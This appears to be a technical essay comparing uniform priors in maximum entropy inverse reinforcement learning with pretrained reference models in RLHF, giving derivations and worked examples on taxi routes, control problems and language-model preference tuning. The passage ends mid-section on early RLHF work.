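# Uniform prior or pretrained reference model: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and reference-free preference methods

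## One formula with two choices of prior

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Developers use it in the later stages of training language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring function rates it, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Reward alone is a poor target, for reasons given below, so most methods add a second term that keeps the model close to some default behaviour.

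Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, starts from a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits language models to human judgements, uses the same formula but starts from a language model that already writes passable answers. Newer preference methods remove this reference model from the formula, and it is not obvious what prior, if any, remains.

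### Policy, reward and divergence

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, an action could be a single token (a word or a piece of one) or an entire response. Here it is the entire response. Given a prompt x, the model produces a response y with probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the response receives one reward r(x, y). This one-step setting is called a contextual bandit. It suits human feedback because people judge an answer after reading all of it. However, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice standard RLHF works token by token, with the learned reward arriving only at the last one. The formulas below hold the prompt x fixed and leave it out.

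The expected reward of a policy, E[r], is the average of r(y) weighted by π(y). If training maximises only this, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it, and that nobody would want a model that could write only one thing. They concede that a user may care about only the single best output in translation or summarisation, but note that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty.

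Two quantities describe how far a policy is from collapse. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one response has probability one, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when all N available responses are equally likely. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from some other distribution p:

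KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/p(y)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because it averages over the policy's own responses, it is large when the policy often produces something p makes very rare, but much smaller when the policy merely stops producing some of what p allows.

### The objective and its solution

Both traditions maximise the same expression:

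J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖p)

The distribution p is the prior, which the optimal policy equals when the reward is constant. The positive number β is the temperature, which sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the prior. Notation varies a good deal in this literature, so from here on β is always the weight on KL divergence and α is the weight on entropy.

The policy that maximises J is

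π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where the normaliser Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add to one. In words, take the prior, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

The shortest proof is the one that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) give in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, where β appears as τ. Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. Put this expression in place of r in the objective. The log p terms cancel, and what remains is

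J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. Differentiating J with respect to each probability, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives log π(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant. The first proof has the advantage of showing that maximising J is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from one fixed target, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives. This target is the prior reweighted by the reward, whereas the penalty in J measures divergence from the prior itself.

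Korbak and colleagues read the target as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the prior is a belief about what text looks like, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, the KL term is part of the definition of the target rather than a safeguard added to reinforcement learning. The formula also applies regardless of where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to rewards learned from human preferences and to verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct.

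Some properties of the solution matter later. Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The policy's odds between any two responses are the prior odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. The policy approaches the prior as β grows and concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β approaches zero. Since only the ratio r/β appears, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. A response with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever finite reward it earns.

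Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so nobody can compute π* directly and sample from it. Training only approximates π*, the optimum of the objective, and a real network may stop well short of it or be unable to represent it exactly.

### What a uniform prior does to the formula

Suppose the prior gives each of N responses the same probability, 1/N. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(y) log π(y) + log N = log N − H(π)

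The divergence from the uniform distribution is just the shortfall of entropy from its maximum. Because log N is the same for every policy, it drops out of the maximisation, and the objective becomes

E[r] + α H(π)

with α equal to the old β. The solution loses its prior factor, leaving π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α), where ∝ means "proportional to". Dymetman (2026) works this case through in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and identifies it as the standard objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats maximum entropy as KL control with a uniform prior. For language models, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, set out the same objective with the whole response as the action (they begin with α for its weight and switch to β once they divide by response length).

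Dymetman traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and the uniform-prior case to Ziebart (2010). He writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

Whether a uniform prior is a sensible default depends heavily on what the actions are. A robot that can turn left, turn right or go straight has only three actions, all of them meaningful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a uniform prior makes each one as likely as a good answer. It also requires a cap on length, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many responses. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) accepts the usual motives for an entropy term, such as better exploration and robustness, but calls the uniform choice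 "less obvious" when the action space is large. That remark was about control problems, but it applies far more strongly to text unless the reward rules out the gibberish.

### Where the reference model and the reward come from

RLHF takes its prior from supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a language model pretrained on a very large body of text and train it further to imitate good responses to the kind of prompt they care about. They then freeze a copy, which serves as the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) note in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference model is typically also the starting point for preference training.

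The reward usually comes from comparisons. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

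Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training chooses the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. This is harmless because a constant added to every response's reward cancels against Z and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

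### Three responses

Let there be only three possible responses to a prompt. A is plain and B is helpful. C is garbled, but it happens to contain features that the reward model has learned to score highly. With β = 1 the two priors lead to these policies:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Policy with reference prior | Policy with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
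| A (plain) | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.457 | 0.122 |
| B (helpful) | 0.29 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.514 | 0.331 |
| C (garbled) | 0.01 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.029 | 0.547 |

For the reference prior, multiplying the second column by the fourth gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.045. Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 1.533, gives the tilted reference, which is the reference model after the reward has reweighted it. For the uniform prior, dividing each entry in the fourth column by the column's sum, 8.20, gives the probabilities.

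Both policies use the same faulty reward. With the reference prior, the helpful response becomes the most likely one and the garbled response stays below 3%, while the uniform prior makes the model produce the garbled response more than half the time. Expected reward is nevertheless higher with the uniform prior (1.15 versus 0.56), so anyone who watched only the reward would pick the worse policy. The way people collect comparisons makes such errors likely. If annotators judge pairs drawn from the reference model, the garbled response appears in only about 2% of pairs, so the reward model has little data from which to learn that it is bad.

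This protection weakens as β falls. The reference model makes B 29 times as likely as C, which outweighs C's extra half point of reward only while β is above roughly 0.15. At β = 0.1, C gets 84% of the probability even with the reference prior. The formula also doesn't distinguish a garbled response from an excellent but unusual one. If C had been a brilliant answer that the fine-tuned model almost never wrote, the reference prior would have been the wrong choice, because C would still have got less than 3% of the probability.

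### Moving the prior into the reward

So far the two choices look like different assumptions about the world. They are closer than that. Split the logarithm inside the KL divergence, and the objective becomes

E[r] − β KL(π‖p) = E[r + β log p] + β H(π)

KL regularisation towards a prior p with reward r is exactly entropy regularisation with reward r + β log p. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues write the RLHF objective in the entropy-regularised form. Levine (2018) made the same observation earlier and in more general terms in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Assuming a uniform prior over actions loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior.

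In the example, the new rewards are 0 + log 0.70 = −0.36 for A, 1 + log 0.29 = −0.24 for B and 1.5 + log 0.01 = −3.11 for C. Combining these rewards with the uniform prior gives the tilted reference, with probabilities of 0.457 for A, 0.514 for B and 0.029 for C. Someone who saw only the final policy could not tell which prior had produced it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, consider a prior that is the optimal maximum entropy policy for some earlier reward, with the same temperature. In that case β log p equals the earlier reward up to a constant, and KL regularisation amounts to adding the two rewards. A reference model would then represent a reward that favours text like its training data. This is a strong condition, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real prior may not be optimal and its temperature may be unknown. They therefore propose separate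 weights, ω on log p and α on entropy, which makes the solution proportional to p(y)^(ω/α) · exp(r(y)/α). Setting ω to zero gives the uniform prior, setting it to α gives the usual KL objective, and ω can vary continuously between them. With α = 1 and ω = 0.5, the three responses get probabilities of 0.304, 0.533 and 0.163.

The two choices of prior are algebraically equivalent, but in practice they differ in where the term β log p comes from. A reference model supplies it for every response, including those that no annotator has seen. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this separation of reward and prior to train a reward once and then combine it with a different pretrained model, which supplies its own prior. With a uniform prior, whatever the term contributes has to come from the data. For comparisons alone to yield the tilted reference in the example,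 annotators would have to prefer B to C about 95% of the time, and there would have to be enough comparisons involving C to establish that rate.

They would also have to prefer B to A only 53% of the time, compared with 73% under the original rewards. Anyone who accepts a reference model accepts both the useful information that C is garbled and the information that plain answers are common, which has no bearing on whether they are good.

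Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses a uniform prior, so every preference among actions has to be learned from the data. RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) take the prior from a pretrained reference model and use the data only to correct it. DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, but without a separate reward model. SimPO and ORPO are preference losses that use the comparisons and the policy's own probabilities without a reference model. They assume that other parts of the loss can replace it.

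## The case for a uniform prior in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches skilled people, such as experienced drivers choosing routes through a city, and looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Behaviour alone never determines the reward uniquely, and the uniform prior was introduced to address this basic problem.

### Many rewards and many distributions

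Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a trip as a path ζ through a network of road segments. Each segment has features, such as its road type, its speed and the kind of turn it involves, and f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along the path. The reward is a weighted sum of these totals:

r(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

The observer wants to learn the weights θ. Suppose three routes with zero, one and two left turns join two places, and drivers average half a left turn per trip. If left turns are the only feature, a negative weight makes only the first route optimal, and a positive weight makes only the third optimal. All these drivers behave optimally only if the weight is zero, but then every route is equally good, so the weight does not explain the drivers' choices.

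Ziebart and colleagues point out that this degenerate answer exists for any set of demonstrations. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) tried to rule it out with maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrated behaviour clearly higher than every alternative, but no such reward exists for inconsistent drivers like these.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) had proposed matching features instead. The learner looks for behaviour whose average feature totals equal the demonstrated averages, f̃. Because the reward is linear in the features, behaviour that matches these averages earns the same expected reward as the drivers' behaviour, whatever the true weights are. The learner therefore doesn't need to recover the weights to do as well as the drivers.

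Matching is also ambiguous, however. A learner could average half a left turn per trip by dividing trips evenly between the first two routes, by taking the first route three times in four and the third otherwise, or by using any of infinitely many other mixtures. The even split implies that nobody takes the third route, and the other mixture implies that nobody takes the second, but the average supports neither conclusion.

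### The maximum entropy solution

The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues take from Jaynes (1957), resolves this by selecting the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints. They use it because this distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as feature matching requires.

Finding the distribution is a constrained maximisation. Attach multipliers θ to the feature constraints and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities add to one:

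Λ = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + μ − 1, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

This is the uniform-prior policy from the previous section with α = 1. A separate α is unnecessary because the learner can scale the reward weights instead. The exponential form of the route probabilities follows from maximizing entropy under the constraints, not from an assumption about how drivers choose routes. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce those constraints.

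To find the weights, the learner maximises the average log probability of the demonstrated paths, ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is the model's own expected feature total, so the gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. In the example, a learner that starts at θ = 0 gives each route a probability of 1/3 and expects one left turn per trip. The drivers average half a turn, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight falls. It settles at θ = −0.83, where the three routes have probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. When actions have certain outcomes, ℓ has no local peaks to trap the search.

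A real city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes instead. The backward pass accumulates the terms of Z from the destination outwards, and the forward pass computes how often paths drawn from the model use each segment.

Maximum entropy determines which distribution to use, but it doesn't fully determine the reward, because demonstrations, like comparisons, don't reveal the reward's absolute level. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning represents this ambiguity more explicitly by computing a probability distribution over all the rewards that fit. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the Bayesian approach had worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods derived from maximum entropy had scaled to high-dimensional ones.

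### Random outcomes

The account so far assumes that each action has only one possible result. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues handled random results with an approximation that multiplies the exponentiated reward of each path by the probability of the random events along it. They justified this by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Where the assumption fails, the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a driver can take a main road with a reward of 2 or a shortcut over a level crossing. The crossing is open half the time, for a reward of 4, and closed half the time, for a reward of −4. The main road gets a weight of exp(2) = 7.4. The shortcut gets ½exp(4) + ½exp(−4) = 27.3, nearly all of it from the open case. The model therefore predicts that 79% of drivers will take the shortcut, even though its average reward is zero, because the approximation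 in effect treats whether the crossing is open as part of the driver's choice.

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a doctoral thesis, develops a principle for settings in which information arrives over time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give the equations in compact form. They maximise causal entropy, which is the sum over time steps of the entropy of each action given only the states and actions up to that point:

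H = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

A driver who has not reached the crossing cannot yet react to whether it is open, and this definition respects that. The constraints still require the average features to match. When each state depends only on the previous state and action, the solution is a recursion that runs backwards from the last step:

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

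π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state over the random outcomes. That term is absent at the last step, which has no next state. V is a soft maximum, so it is close to the highest Q when one action is much better than the rest. Replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum gives the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. For the level crossing, Q is 2 for the main road and 0 for the shortcut, which gives the shortcut a probability of 12%.

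### Where the uniform prior sits

No prior appears in these equations. To see where it went, write the recursion for a general prior p(a|s) over the actions in each state, with β = 1. The formula for Q stays as it was, but the other two lines become

V(s) = log Σₐ p(a|s) exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

If every state has N actions and the prior is uniform, then p(a|s) = 1/N, and each remaining step lowers V by log N, so with k steps left V is lower by k log N. All actions available at that point lead to states with the same number of steps left, so their Q values fall by the same amount. This shared reduction cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so the policy is identical to the one without a prior.

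The cancellation requires every state to offer the same number of actions and every path to have the same length. Road networks satisfy neither condition. In an example from the 2008 paper, three paths with equal rewards lead from A to B. One splits off at A, while the other two share their first stretch and divide later. With all rewards at zero, the equations without a prior give the later fork a value of V = log 2, because two paths lead on from it. The driver at A therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3, and each complete path has probability 1/3. Under a uniform prior over actions, V at the fork is zero and the driver turns either way at A with probability 1/2, so the path that splits off at A has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each.

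"Uniform" can mean uniform over the actions at each junction or over whole paths. When outcomes are certain, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is uniform over whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues regard the 50–25–25 split as a fault, which they call label bias, because a path loses probability merely for passing through more junctions. They also observe that the split differs for the return trip from B to A.

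The distinction matters less when the features are rich enough. A uniform prior over actions adds −log N(s) at each state s, where N(s) is the number of available actions. This has the same form as a penalty for visiting the state, so a learner with a separate weight for every state can offset it. A learner with few features may be able to offset only part of it. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi experiment learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment to discourage routes made up of many short roads. A penalty of that form could also offset a uniform prior over actions if every junction offered the same number of turns.

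### A guarantee against the worst case

It isn't obvious that having no preferences beyond the data should lead to good predictions, but Ziebart and colleagues give a reason to expect this in their 2010 paper, which treats prediction as a game. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible path, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the path the driver actually takes. This log-loss is small if that probability was high and infinite if it was zero. The forecaster knows the average features, and an opponent may choose any behaviour consistent with them. The maximum causal entropy distribution minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected loss.

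When outcomes are certain, the proof takes a few lines. Let P* be the maximum entropy distribution, with log P*(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) − log Z. If the drivers' true distribution is R, the expected loss is log Z − θ·E[f]. Since R matches the demonstrated features, E[f] = f̃, and the loss is the same for every R that the opponent may choose. In the left-turn example it is 0.90 whether the drivers divide their trips between the first two routes, mix the first with the third, or follow P* itself. For any other forecast G, the opponent can choose R = P*, which makes the expected loss H(P*) + KL(P*‖G), and this exceeds H(P*) = 0.90. For example, a forecast of an even split between the first two routes has an infinite loss the first time a driver takes the third.

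The result for random outcomes holds only if the forecaster knows the probabilities of those outcomes, and both versions require accurate feature averages. A more serious limitation is that taxi drivers don't choose their routes to make the forecaster do badly. Someone who knows that drivers rarely leave the main roads can use that knowledge to do better on average than P*, but will do worse in a city where it is false. The uniform prior protects against that kind of error, and this protection is more useful the less the forecaster knows.

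The guarantee also concerns prediction rather than action. A forecaster should spread probability over the routes drivers might take, but that doesn't mean a machine should choose its own actions at random. For the helicopter experiment in the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues simulated five hovering flights of 100 time steps each, adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They used maximum causal entropy to learn a cost function from these imperfect flights, then built the controller that was optimal for that cost rather than one that acted at random.

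The resulting controller had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. For quadratic costs like this one, the theory guarantees that it will do at least as well as them. Maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes a flight with the demonstrated features optimal. Entropy helped interpret the noisy demonstrations but was not needed in the final controller.

### Predicting taxi routes

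In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the GPS traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between segments, then split the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on 20% of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Their 22 features were the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind.

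Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The time-based model chose the fastest route according to road speeds. The action-based model, which earlier work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had used, chose each turn with a probability proportional to the exponential of the best reward obtainable after it. Ziebart and colleagues evaluated this model by its most probable route and by the route with the highest total learned reward.

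| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy performed best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. The gain in route prediction was modest. Compared with the best alternative, the model matched about one percentage point more of the distance and closely matched about two percentage points more of the trips. The gain in probability was larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave a typical path nearly three times the probability that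 the action-based model did. It is unclear which paths this measure covers, because the paper's text refers to the training set and the table's caption refers to withheld trips.

The experiment shows that distributing probability across whole paths works better than distributing it among the turns at each junction. This is weaker evidence for a uniform prior than it appears, because none of the baselines used an informative prior over routes, such as one built from the roads drivers commonly take. The experiment therefore could not show whether such a prior would have helped.

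To save computation and limit routes that go round in circles, the learner in the experiment considered only a fixed class of "reasonably good paths". The prior was therefore not uniform over all possible paths. It gave every path outside that class a probability of zero, which is a strong but sensible assumption about how people drive.

Elsewhere in the paper, Ziebart and colleagues explicitly use an informative prior. They apply Bayes' rule to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, and they estimate the prior over five destinations from how often drivers went to each one in the training data. In one illustration, a car is heading west, which makes the eastern destinations improbable, and the split of the remaining probability between the two western ones depends mainly on the prior.

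### Is uniform neutral?

The argument for maximum entropy rests on the idea that a uniform distribution expresses no preference, which is true only relative to a particular list of options. Suppose two routes have equal rewards, so each gets a probability of 1/2. If the map lists one of them twice, perhaps because of a mapping error, each of the three listed paths gets 1/3 and the duplicated route gets 2/3 in total, even though the roads and the drivers' tastes have not changed.

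Choice theorists know this as the red bus, blue bus problem. Suppose commuters are indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, a model of this exponential form predicts that the share of trips by bus will rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although no commuter cares about the colour. In general, listing an option n times has the same effect as adding α log n to its reward, which is 0.69 for two copies and α = 1.

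Learning from data can hide the error without removing it. Suppose drivers use the two routes equally, the map lists the first one twice, and a feature identifies the first route. Feature matching makes the two copies' probabilities add up to 1/2, so the predictions are correct, but this requires giving the feature a weight of −0.69. That weight implies that drivers dislike the first route, when they are indifferent between the two. In a city whose map has no duplicates, the learned reward would predict that only a third of drivers choose a road with that feature. The error wouldn't matter for a method meant only to imitate drivers on the original map, but rewards are usually learned for use elsewhere.

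Of the three paths from A to B, two share their first stretch. If those two separate only to pass on either side of a small square, most people would call them a single route with a trivial variation, and the 50–25–25 split that Ziebart and colleagues reject would be the better prediction. If they diverge for ten miles, equal thirds are more reasonable. Neither rule is right in general, because the best prediction depends on how similar the options are, and counting them doesn't measure that.

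Continuous quantities raise the same problem without any duplicates. Suppose we know only that a driver's speed is between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour. A uniform distribution over speed puts the chance of exceeding 40 at 2/3. But we could also describe the driver by the time taken per kilometre, which is between one and two minutes. A uniform distribution over that time puts the chance of exceeding 40 kilometres per hour at 1/2.

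A defender of maximum entropy can answer that anyone who knows two entries are the same road should merge them before starting, which works for exact copies. But many routes through a city share most of their length with many others, and there is no obvious point at which two routes become one. Deciding how much to discount these near-copies means choosing a prior that is not uniform over the list.

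### Using a default that is already known

Nothing in the method prevents such a choice. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace entropy with KL divergence from a distribution Q(ζ), which describes the paths that some baseline policy would produce. The learner looks for the distribution P that minimises KL(P‖Q) while keeping each average feature within a tolerance εᵢ of its demonstrated value. The solution is

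P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

with Z(θ) = Σ Q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)). When Q is uniform, this is the maximum entropy formula again, apart from the tolerances, which act as a penalty on large weights. With an informative Q, the duplicated road causes no trouble. Give each copy a prior probability of 1/4 and the other road 1/2, and with equal rewards the final probabilities are the same. Someone still has to recognise the copies, but the method now has a place to put that knowledge, and the reward weights need not absorb it.

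Boularias and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid needing a model of how actions change the world. Their learner samples paths from any convenient policy and weights each one by U(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / π(ζ), where U is the probability of the path's actions under the baseline policy and π is their probability under the sampling policy. The probabilities of the random outcomes appear in both the target and sampling distributions, so they cancel.

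On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both the new method and a version of maximum entropy that used a learned model came close to the expert with ten demonstrations. In a 50-by-50 grid, the learned model was inaccurate and maximum entropy did not find the reward at the goal, while the new method recovered a reward similar to the expert's. In the ball-in-a-cup game, the new method learned from ten recorded human movements and reached a 100% success rate with 1,000 sampled paths, averaged over three runs.

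These results support learning without a model. They provide little evidence about the value of an informative prior, because the paper doesn't specify the baseline policy behind Q in the experiments or compare one baseline with another.

Control theory offers a case in which the default has a physical meaning. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, starts from passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities with which a system moves from state x to state x′ when nobody controls it. A controller may replace them with any other probabilities u(x′|x), provided that it never makes an impossible transition possible. In each state it pays a cost of

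q(x) + KL(u(·|x)‖p(·|x))

where q(x) measures how undesirable the state is. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). The optimal choice is

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y)

where the sum runs over all next states y. This is the familiar tilted prior, with the value of the next state in place of an immediate reward. Because z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(y|x) z(y), which is linear in z, finding the optimal controls reduces to solving a system of linear equations.

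Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that incurs a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. The coin can be biased, but this adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from its original distribution. The optimal chance of heads is 27%, because eliminating heads would add a larger penalty than it removes. If the coin naturally landed heads 90% of the time, the optimal chance would be 77% under the same penalties.

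Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, apply this framework to inverse reinforcement learning. The probability of a path under optimal control is its passive probability multiplied by exp(−Σ q) and divided by a constant that depends on the starting state. Comparing this with the 2008 formula, they conclude that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the passive dynamics are uniform. They call this restriction "particularly problematic" for physical systems, which have momentum, gravity and springs that a good controller exploits. For example, an uncontrolled pendulum doesn't move to every possible position with equal probability, and an algorithm that assumes it does will attribute its swing to preferences.

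Their own numerical comparison uses a grid world with uniform passive dynamics, where their preferred algorithm infers the same costs as the maximum entropy method about 20 times faster. Todorov also notes that the passive dynamics for discrete problems will usually be a random walk. An informative default is natural mainly in problems where physics provides one.

When the passive dynamics are known, Dvijotham and Todorov can recover a unique cost function from the optimal policy, which general inverse reinforcement learning cannot do. But the inferred cost depends on the dynamics assumed. An observer who sees Todorov's coin land heads 27% of the time will infer that heads costs 1 if they assume the uncontrolled coin is fair, 0 if they assume it lands heads 27% of the time, and 3.2 if they assume it lands heads 90% of the time. The observer cannot tell which assumption is right by watching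 the controlled coin. One could test an uncontrolled coin or pendulum by experiment, but nobody has a record of how taxi drivers would cross Pittsburgh if they had no preferences about roads. A uniform prior is easier to defend in that case, provided the list of routes is sensible.

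## The case for a pretrained reference model in RLHF

For text, the options are all possible strings of tokens, and very few of them make sense. A rough count shows how strongly the reward would have to favor sensible strings if the prior were uniform.

### Counting strings

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every response is 20 tokens long. There are 50,000^20 possible responses, or about e^216. Far fewer of them are fluent. If a good language model's uncertainty is about 3 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural), that is equivalent to choosing among e^3, or about 20, equally likely tokens at each position. This gives about e^60 fluent responses. The 20 tokens and the 3 nats are illustrative.

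Suppose every fluent response earns a reward Δ higher than every string of gibberish. Under a uniform prior at temperature β, the fluent responses have a total weight of e^60 · exp(Δ/β), and the gibberish has a total weight of e^216. Fluent text gets half the probability only when Δ reaches 156β, and 99% only when Δ reaches about 161β. The required gap grows by about 7.8β with each extra token, so responses of 100 tokens would need a gap of about 780β.

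Human comparisons cannot provide a reward gap this large. With β = 0.1, the gap is 15.6, and under the Bradley–Terry model annotators would choose the gibberish about once in six million comparisons. No practical dataset could establish a rate that low, especially one whose responses come from a fine-tuned model that rarely writes gibberish. A smaller β shrinks the required gap, but it also concentrates the policy on whatever the reward model scores highest.

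With a reference model as the prior, fluent text doesn't need a higher reward than gibberish to be more likely. If the reference model writes gibberish once in a million responses, so does the policy when all rewards are equal. Gibberish would need a reward 13.8β higher than that of fluent text to make up half of the policy's responses.

### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used this idea to generate music. They trained a recurrent network, an older kind of neural network that produces a sequence one element at a time, to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes tended to wander, so they wanted to reward it for following the rules of music theory. But those rules capture only part of what makes a tune good, and in earlier work reinforcement learning had overwritten what the network learned from data. They therefore kept a frozen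 copy of the network to serve as the prior p, and maximised

E[r]/c − KL(π‖p)

Multiplying by c gives the objective J, with c in the role of β.

Jaques and colleagues also tried adding log p to the reward without an entropy term. The best policy is then deterministic, because nothing offsets the advantage of always choosing the highest-value note. In the full KL penalty, the log p term favours plausible sequences, while the −log π term keeps the policy from producing the same sequence every time. They report that raters found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and that in a second application the method generated a higher share of valid molecules. They knew of the link to inverse reinforcement learning, and describe the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues as KL control with "a flat, improper prior" (an improper prior's weights need not add to one).

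*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits the penalty to later work on dialogue by Jaques and others, from 2019, but the objective was already in place for melodies. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, then applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was rewarded with

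R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y)/p(y)]

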